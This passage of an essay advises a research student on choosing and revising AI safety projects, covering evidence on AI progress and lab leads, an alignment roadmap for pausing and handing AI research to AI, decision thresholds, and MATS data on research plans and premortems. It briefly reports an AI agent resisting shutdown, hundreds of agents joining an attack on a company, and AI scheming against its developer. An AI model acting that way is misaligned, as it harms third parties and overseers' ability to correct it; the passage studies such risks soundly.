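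The evidence is much less informative about whether developers get a second attempt. That depends on whether they notice an agent resisting shutdown and can correct it before a more capable one replaces it. A faster pace only shortens the time they have. None of these figures measures world output, the basis of Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

### Evidence on a single leader

In 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI found that a new model had taken the top position in its index 17 times since February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*. GPT-4 had led for about a year. Since then, the median stay at the top was about seven weeks and the longest just over three months.

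Epoch AI's total is weaker evidence against one system getting far ahead than it looks, because it includes cases where a company replaced its own best model. Globaia, a website that uses the same index, counts 12 times when the lead passed from one laboratory to another. That number suits the student's purpose better, and it still suggests that no company has kept the lead for long.

The size of the lead matters too. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It also finds that models with published weights, which anyone can run, have been about 4 months behind the best closed models since January 2026. A government deciding whether a rival could catch up would find these figures more useful than the number of times the leader has changed.

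All of this evidence comes from models that outsiders can test. METR's November investigation covered three unreleased models that Anthropic had trained between July and October, and the acceleration came from models like these. A company could fall behind in the public ranking while it was ahead in private. The past is also a poor guide to what would happen if AI research became self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in skill between developers could then become large differences in capability. If progress were twice as fast, a rival that was still seven months behind would be twice as far behind in capability.

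In August 2026, METR reported that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is evidence about the fourth row of the record rather than the third, since all the agents belonged to one developer. It shows that large numbers of agents can act together, but it doesn't show whether stopping one would stop the rest. The student can reasonably conclude that no developer has been far ahead in public so far, and that a theorem about one isolated agent leaves out agents acting together, which has already happened.

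### A plan with its revisions written in advance

The AI 2040 alignment roadmap is a published example of planned revision. It is a rough draft of what a responsible AI company should do if it leads its competitors by 1 to 12 months. In the expected scenario, the company keeps making its AI more capable until the AI could take over AI research and safety work. The company then pauses, uses most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy, and hands it the management of further AI development.

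The roadmap also describes how the timing of the pause should change if events turn out differently:

- If the company's methods for controlling its AI won't last until the planned pause, it may need to pause sooner.
- If it has an unusually large lead, it can afford an additional pause beforehand.
- If its security is poor and China advances mostly by copying leaked models, slowing down early costs the company little, because China will slow down too.
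- If it has reliable ways to prevent a more capable AI from scheming against it, but hasn't finished preparing for the handover, it can go further before pausing.

Each of these links a failed assumption to a different action, which is the purpose of the student's last column. Someone who disagrees with the expected scenario can still use the plan. The roadmap is weaker on signposts. It gives a rough threshold for the end of the preparation phase, when AI triples the effective labour going into AI research, but none for "a large lead" or "poor security", so a company under pressure could dispute whether either condition applied. Even the tripling is easy to misread, because METR's 1.9 is the growth in capabilities, not research labour.

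The roadmap predicts that companies will behave much less reasonably in practice than it describes, scaling up too quickly and letting control pass to AI without deciding to hand it over. They may therefore fail to carry out a revision even if it was written down in advance.

### How often is too often?

A student who changed plans after every model announcement would struggle to finish a proof. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored almost six points above the company's earlier trend, or about five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, scored within about a point of that trend. The student would have shortened the project after the first release and lengthened it again after the second. Opus 4.7 was also less capable than Mythos Preview, so its score was weak evidence of how fast the best models were improving.

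A two-year project with a review every three months has eight reviews. If each has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. If the student acts only after alarms at two reviews in a row, the chance of acting on false alarms falls to about 6%. This assumes that the alarms are independent, which two alarms won't be if they come from the same excited discussion.

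Waiting for the next review has a cost as well. Let s be the months of useful work the student would lose by switching when the assumption still holds, and d the months wasted by carrying on when it has failed. If r is the probability that it has failed, switching is better when

r × d > (1 − r) × s, or r > s/(s + d).

One month into the proof, s is 1 and d is 3, so the student should switch if r is above 25%. A year in, with nine months of work that wouldn't carry over to another project, the threshold is 75%. Switching away from theory that takes years therefore requires stronger evidence of failure the further the work has progressed. The nine months count only because they would still be worth something if the assumption held, not because the effort has already been spent.

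The threshold applies to abandoning the project. Changing a probability in the record takes a minute, and cheap hedges don't need nearly as much evidence. For the larger decision, the student could adopt this rule:

An assumption counts as failed if its signpost has occurred, a second, independent source confirms this, and both still hold at the next review. Otherwise, only its probability needs to change, and the work can continue.

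The rule needs two exceptions. If waiting until the next review would leave too little time to respond, the student should act on the first clear sign. The student can also revise an assumption without any new event if an argument refutes it, for example by exposing a mistake in the reasoning behind it. In that case, the student should be able to explain the mistake without mentioning who has changed their mind.

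Unanticipated events are harder to handle, because the student can choose a signpost afterwards that fits what they already feel. The safest response is to add a new row with its own signpost and judge that row by what happens next.

According to thezvi, METR's November report led many people to expect advanced AI sooner, and METR's own staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Under the rule, the measured 1.9 counts as evidence that the proof will be late. The number of people who changed their minds after reading the report isn't further evidence, because they were all reacting to the same measurement.

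## Does writing the assumptions down lead to better research?

The case for these methods so far rests on arguments and invented probabilities. A student who spends several days on them could reasonably ask whether researchers who write down their assumptions go on to choose better problems. Most of the available data come from MATS, which already required fellows to write a threat model and a theory of change in the winter of 2023–24.

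### Before and after one winter

Ten former fellows graded that winter's research plans. The median total was 76 out of 100, with medians of 15 out of 20 for the threat model or risk factor and 32 out of 40 each for the theory of change and the planned work. Rocket and colleagues conclude that most fellows could formulate and present a research plan effectively. But nobody graded a plan from before the programme, so the scores can't show improvement.

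At the start and end of the programme, fellows also rated their own theory of change from 1 to 10. A 5 meant they had a rough idea of the risks but a weaker grasp of which research agendas would have the most impact. A 10 meant they understood many of the factors that affect how AI develops and had based their research direction on a well-developed theory of change. The average rating rose by 1.25 points, less than the rise for research taste (1.35), technical skill (1.53) or knowledge of other organisations' agendas (1.93).

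Self-ratings can err in both directions. After ten weeks of hearing how experienced researchers justify their projects, a fellow may feel more capable simply because the vocabulary has become familiar. But a fellow who discovers that their project depends on a fixed utility function may rate themselves lower than in January, even though they now understand more. Rocket and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why some fellows' ratings of their skills and knowledge fell.

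The most striking change was in fellows' confidence about submitting a grant proposal. At the start, 69% felt unconfident or very unconfident, and by the end 82% felt confident or very confident. Of the 42 who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund to continue their work, 30 received funding. Rocket and colleagues partly credit the plan, which MATS had modelled on the fund's application. One of the fund's grantmakers also ran a workshop for the fellows, and many fellows reused parts of their plans when they applied, so the rise in their confidence is unsurprising.

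MATS treats outside funding as an external evaluation of a fellow's research, and a grantmaker has less of a stake in the project than its mentor. But a funder who asks much the same questions the fellow already answered in the plan will tend to reward the same strengths, including persuasive writing, and may miss the same unstated assumptions.

These figures also lack a comparison group. The fellows met their mentors every week, went to talks and discussed strategy, so they would probably have improved without writing a plan. To credit the plan with any of the 1.25 points, MATS would have needed similar fellows who did everything except write a plan. The plans were also due halfway through the research phase, so even a large effect on the fellows' thinking would mostly have come too late to change which problem they chose.

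### Do better plans go with better work?

An analysis dated 10 May 2026 compares plan scores with fellows' later results. It is one of 31 analyses with an overview attributed to MATS (2026), but the evidence that MATS stands behind them is indirect. They name no author and appear on a website separate from MATS's. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists the same numbers of fellows (120) and mentors (100) but doesn't mention the analyses, and no public statement from MATS seems to confirm them. They also describe the summer cohort as having run, although they are dated about three weeks before it was due to start. The figures are still detailed enough to be worth examining.

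The author calculated rank correlations, which measure how far two lists put people in the same order. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the opposite order. If r is the correlation and n is the number of fellows, a rough 95% confidence interval is

r ± 2/√n.

For plan scores and mentors' ratings, this gives:

| Cohort | Fellows (n) | Correlation (r) | Rough 95% interval |
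| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seventh | 72 | 0.23 | −0.01 to 0.47 |
| Eighth | 98 | 0.11 | −0.09 to 0.31 |
| Ninth | 86 | 0.06 | −0.16 to 0.28 |

All three intervals include zero, though the first barely does. The analysis attributed to MATS describes the correlation as decreasing, but chance could easily explain the decrease too, because the difference between 0.23 and 0.06 is 0.17, with a standard error of about √(1/72 + 1/86) = 0.16.

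Combining the cohorts gives an average of about 0.13 for 256 fellows, with a margin of 2/√256, or 0.125. This average is barely distinguishable from zero and hard to interpret because the cohorts had different rubrics. Fellows who wrote a plan as a team also seem to have shared a score, so there were fewer independent plans than fellows and the true intervals are wider.

Noise in the scores could hide a stronger relationship. If half of the variation in plan scores and half of the variation in mentors' ratings were noise, the true correlation would be about 0.25, which is twice the observed one but still modest.

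The correlations with publications were even closer to zero, between −0.04 and 0.08. With 76 to 100 fellows in each cohort, the margin of error is at least ±0.2, so these figures don't rule out a modest relationship either.

These correlations, which are near zero, don't show whether writing a plan helps. Even a strong correlation could have arisen because able fellows both write good plans and do good research. And if writing down assumptions improved every fellow's project by the same amount, the fellows would stay in the same order and the correlation wouldn't change. The author may be right to recommend keeping the plan partly as a "forcing function", an obligation that makes people do something they would otherwise put off, but these correlations don't test that.

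Mentors' ratings are also a poor measure of whether a fellow chose a good problem. According to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, each rating is the average of four scores, for skill in the field, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. None of these measures the choice of problem. If a fellow does excellent work proving a theorem that applies to no real agent, the mentor can honestly give high marks for all four, and may have suggested the theorem.

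The four scores also overlap heavily. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single factor, something like overall quality, accounts for 60 to 69% of the variation in them, depending on the cohort. If the scores were unrelated, no factor could account for more than 25%. The likely explanation is a halo effect, in which a mentor impressed by a fellow's coding also gives the fellow higher marks for understanding AI risk.

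Paper counts have a different fault, since the method could lower them by working as intended. A student who checks the assumptions, finds that the theorem would be useless and starts again in week five will probably publish less than one who never checks. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* acknowledges that publication is a narrow outcome. The ninth cohort had also had little time to publish by May 2026, when the tenth was about to begin.

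### Does the expected answer show understanding?

The application for summer 2026 asked people to rank AI risks, and MATS scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. The research streams, which are groups of mentors and fellows with a shared agenda, then listed the applicants they wanted. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, another of the unconfirmed analyses, compares the scores with the lists. In the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants, 3.8% got onto a stream's list, and the proportion rose steadily with the score to 15.1% in the highest fifth.

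This relationship is modest. A randomly chosen listed applicant outscores a randomly chosen unlisted one about 65% of the time. About two-thirds of the listed applicants scored outside the top fifth, so a programme that admitted only the top fifth would have rejected most of the people its mentors wanted.

The analysis calls the score a cheap and effective screen. Its effectiveness depends on whether a high score shows that an applicant understands AI risk or only that they agree with whoever set the reference order. The analysis doesn't identify that person or give the order.

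An imaginary scoring rule shows why the two are hard to separate. Suppose the reference order is takeover by misaligned AI, engineered pandemics, war, gradual loss of human influence and job losses. Let d be the difference between the position an applicant gives a risk and its position in the reference order. The squared differences add up to 40 if the applicant reverses the order completely, so a score from 0 to 100 could be

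100 × (1 − Σd²/40).

An applicant who has studied Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis might move gradual loss of influence from fourth place to first. That moves one risk by three places and three others by one place each, so the squares add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12 and the score is 70. An applicant who has never heard an argument for AI takeover might move it from first place to fourth, which gives the same sum and score. An applicant who learned the expected order from a friend scores 100.

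Conformity is a concern mainly because researchers haven't agreed on how to rank the risks. Respondents to the 2020 survey disagreed widely about which scenarios were likely. An expert with an unusual view would score badly against almost any reference ranking. MATS also wants a diverse portfolio of research bets, and selecting people who rank the risks alike makes that harder.

The streams' lists don't show whether writing assumptions down leads to better research, because mentors may simply prefer applicants who think as they do. No one had yet rated how the summer 2026 fellows performed once they arrived.

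Experts disagree about the order, but some orders are still more sensible than others. Someone who has thought carefully about how AI might cause a catastrophe will probably avoid some mistakes that a newcomer makes, whichever risk they put first. Under the imaginary rule, random orders score 50 on average. The lowest fifth of MATS's applicants averaged 40.5, so if the real rule is similar, many of them may have been guessing.

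A little evidence also suggests that the score measures more than time spent among people who worry about AI. The number of kinds of AI safety activity applicants had taken part in hardly predicted whether a stream would list them. If the score worked only by picking out people who had absorbed the community's opinions, that number should probably have been a better predictor, though it is a crude measure of how much anyone absorbed.

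MATS could separate understanding from agreement by asking applicants for two rankings, their own and the one they think a researcher with a different threat model would give. It already makes this distinction in the scale for knowledge of the field that Rocket and colleagues describe. Fellows deserve a 10 only if researchers at any major alignment organisation would consider them fluent in that organisation's agenda, and they can be fluent in an agenda without agreeing with it.

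### Experiments on imagining failure

Psychologists have run controlled experiments on the premortem, in which people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. Collins reviews this work in *The premortem* and calls it thin.

The idea goes back to a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. They found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. They didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. Collins points out that Gary Klein nevertheless cited the study in his 2007 article on the premortem as showing a 30% increase in people's ability to identify reasons *correctly*. A student who imagines that the theorem has certainly changed nothing can therefore expect to list more explanations, but some of the extra ones may be wrong.

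Klein later tested his own technique with two colleagues in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010). They had 178 university students, working under five different conditions, assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Collins, students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons or only cons, and they regained the most confidence after thinking of solutions.

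Lowering people's confidence makes their forecasts more accurate only if they were overconfident. Suppose the student gives 80% to the assumption that trained agents roughly maximise a fixed utility function, and a premortem lowers this to 60%. One common measure of a forecast's error is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the assumption holds and 0 if it fails. The change reduces the average error from 0.34 to 0.26 if such assumptions hold half the time, but raises it from 0.10 to 0.18 if they hold 90% of the time.

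Gallop and Bischoff (2016) came closer to measuring whether the technique improves plans. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo and recommend changes. The scenario was based on a real project. Experts who didn't know which technique a team had used scored the results. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes. They were also better at finding severe problems that the people on the real project had missed.

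This is encouraging, although 101 people in teams of that size make only about 20 teams. The comparison with the real project is especially useful because it shows that some of the extra risks were real. Nobody can check the student's assumptions against history, since the systems the theorem is about may not exist yet.

The torpedo teams also looked for problems within a project that someone else had already decided to do. The student needs to find out whether their project should go ahead at all, and may have hoped for months that it should. None of these experiments tested the useless-world exercise, in which the project succeeds and makes no difference. They support the narrower claims that people find more problems when they treat a bad outcome as certain, and that teams of experienced people can find some important ones.

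### A study that could answer the question

A fellowship could test the methods by choosing at random which fellows learn them before they pick a project. MATS already has a convenient setting for this, because one coalition of its mentors begins the programme with a session in which dozens of researchers pitch projects. Fellows then have about a week to try some projects before stating their preferences, and they receive their projects from the second week.

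During that week, half of the fellows would spend eight hours on the three methods: writing a theory of change, describing worlds in which the result would be useless, and restating the problem under other threat models. The other half would spend the same time on a different exercise, such as planning experiments in detail. Without this comparison, it would be unclear whether any benefit came from the methods or from thinking longer about the choice. Gandhi (2021) used similar controls in studies of the premortem, where some participants imagined success instead of failure and others did no exercise. The second group could learn the three methods later, when MATS normally asks for the research plan, so nobody would miss out.

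The hardest part is measuring whether fellows chose well without rewarding them for agreeing with the organisers. One solution is to judge each choice by the fellow's own beliefs. Before the pitches, every fellow gives probabilities to a few possible worlds. Researchers with different threat models then score how useful each pitched project's success would be in each world, without knowing who chose it. Suppose a fellow gives the probabilities used earlier to compare the switch-off theorem with research on detecting interference. The theorem's expected usefulness is then 2.4 and detection's is 2.7, so choosing the theorem is a loss of 0.3. The main result would be the difference in average loss between the two groups.

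Under this measure, a fellow with unusual beliefs does well by choosing a project that fits those beliefs. One weakness is that asking everyone for probabilities makes them all think about assumptions, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Another is that fellows in the first group might revise their beliefs during the exercise, so the organisers should ask for the probabilities again at the end of the week and calculate the result with each set.

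A second measure could test whether fellows can find assumptions in someone else's plan. Everyone would read the same plan, from which the organisers had removed several assumptions it depends on, and try to identify them. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a similar exercise that MATS used in admissions, in which 393 applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. The scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with a combined score for research skills, technical ability and soft skills, so the test may have measured a different ability. But the 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools averaged 64, the same as the applicants it rated most highly, so fellows would have to take such a test under supervision.

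The organisers should compare the groups as first assigned, including people who skipped the exercise, because fellows who attend every session probably differ from those who skip some. Many fellows skipped some of the strategy discussions. Fellows in the two groups would also talk to each other. Assigning whole streams at random would reduce this but require more fellows, because people who share a mentor tend to make similar choices.

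The number of fellows limits what the study could detect. With n people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about

2.8 × √(2/n)

standard deviations. If every stream held a pitch session and all 120 fellows took part, n would be 60 and the smallest detectable difference about 0.51. That is a large effect to expect from eight hours. To detect a difference of 0.2, the study would need 392 people in each group, or between six and seven cohorts of that size.

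After two years, assessors who don't know which group each project was in could read the original problem statements and identify the assumptions each project depended on. They could then check which assumptions had failed, how soon the researcher noticed, and whether anyone outside the project had used the result to make a decision. They should also count abandoned projects that other people later completed and found useful. Otherwise, a method that leads researchers to give up good projects could look like a success.
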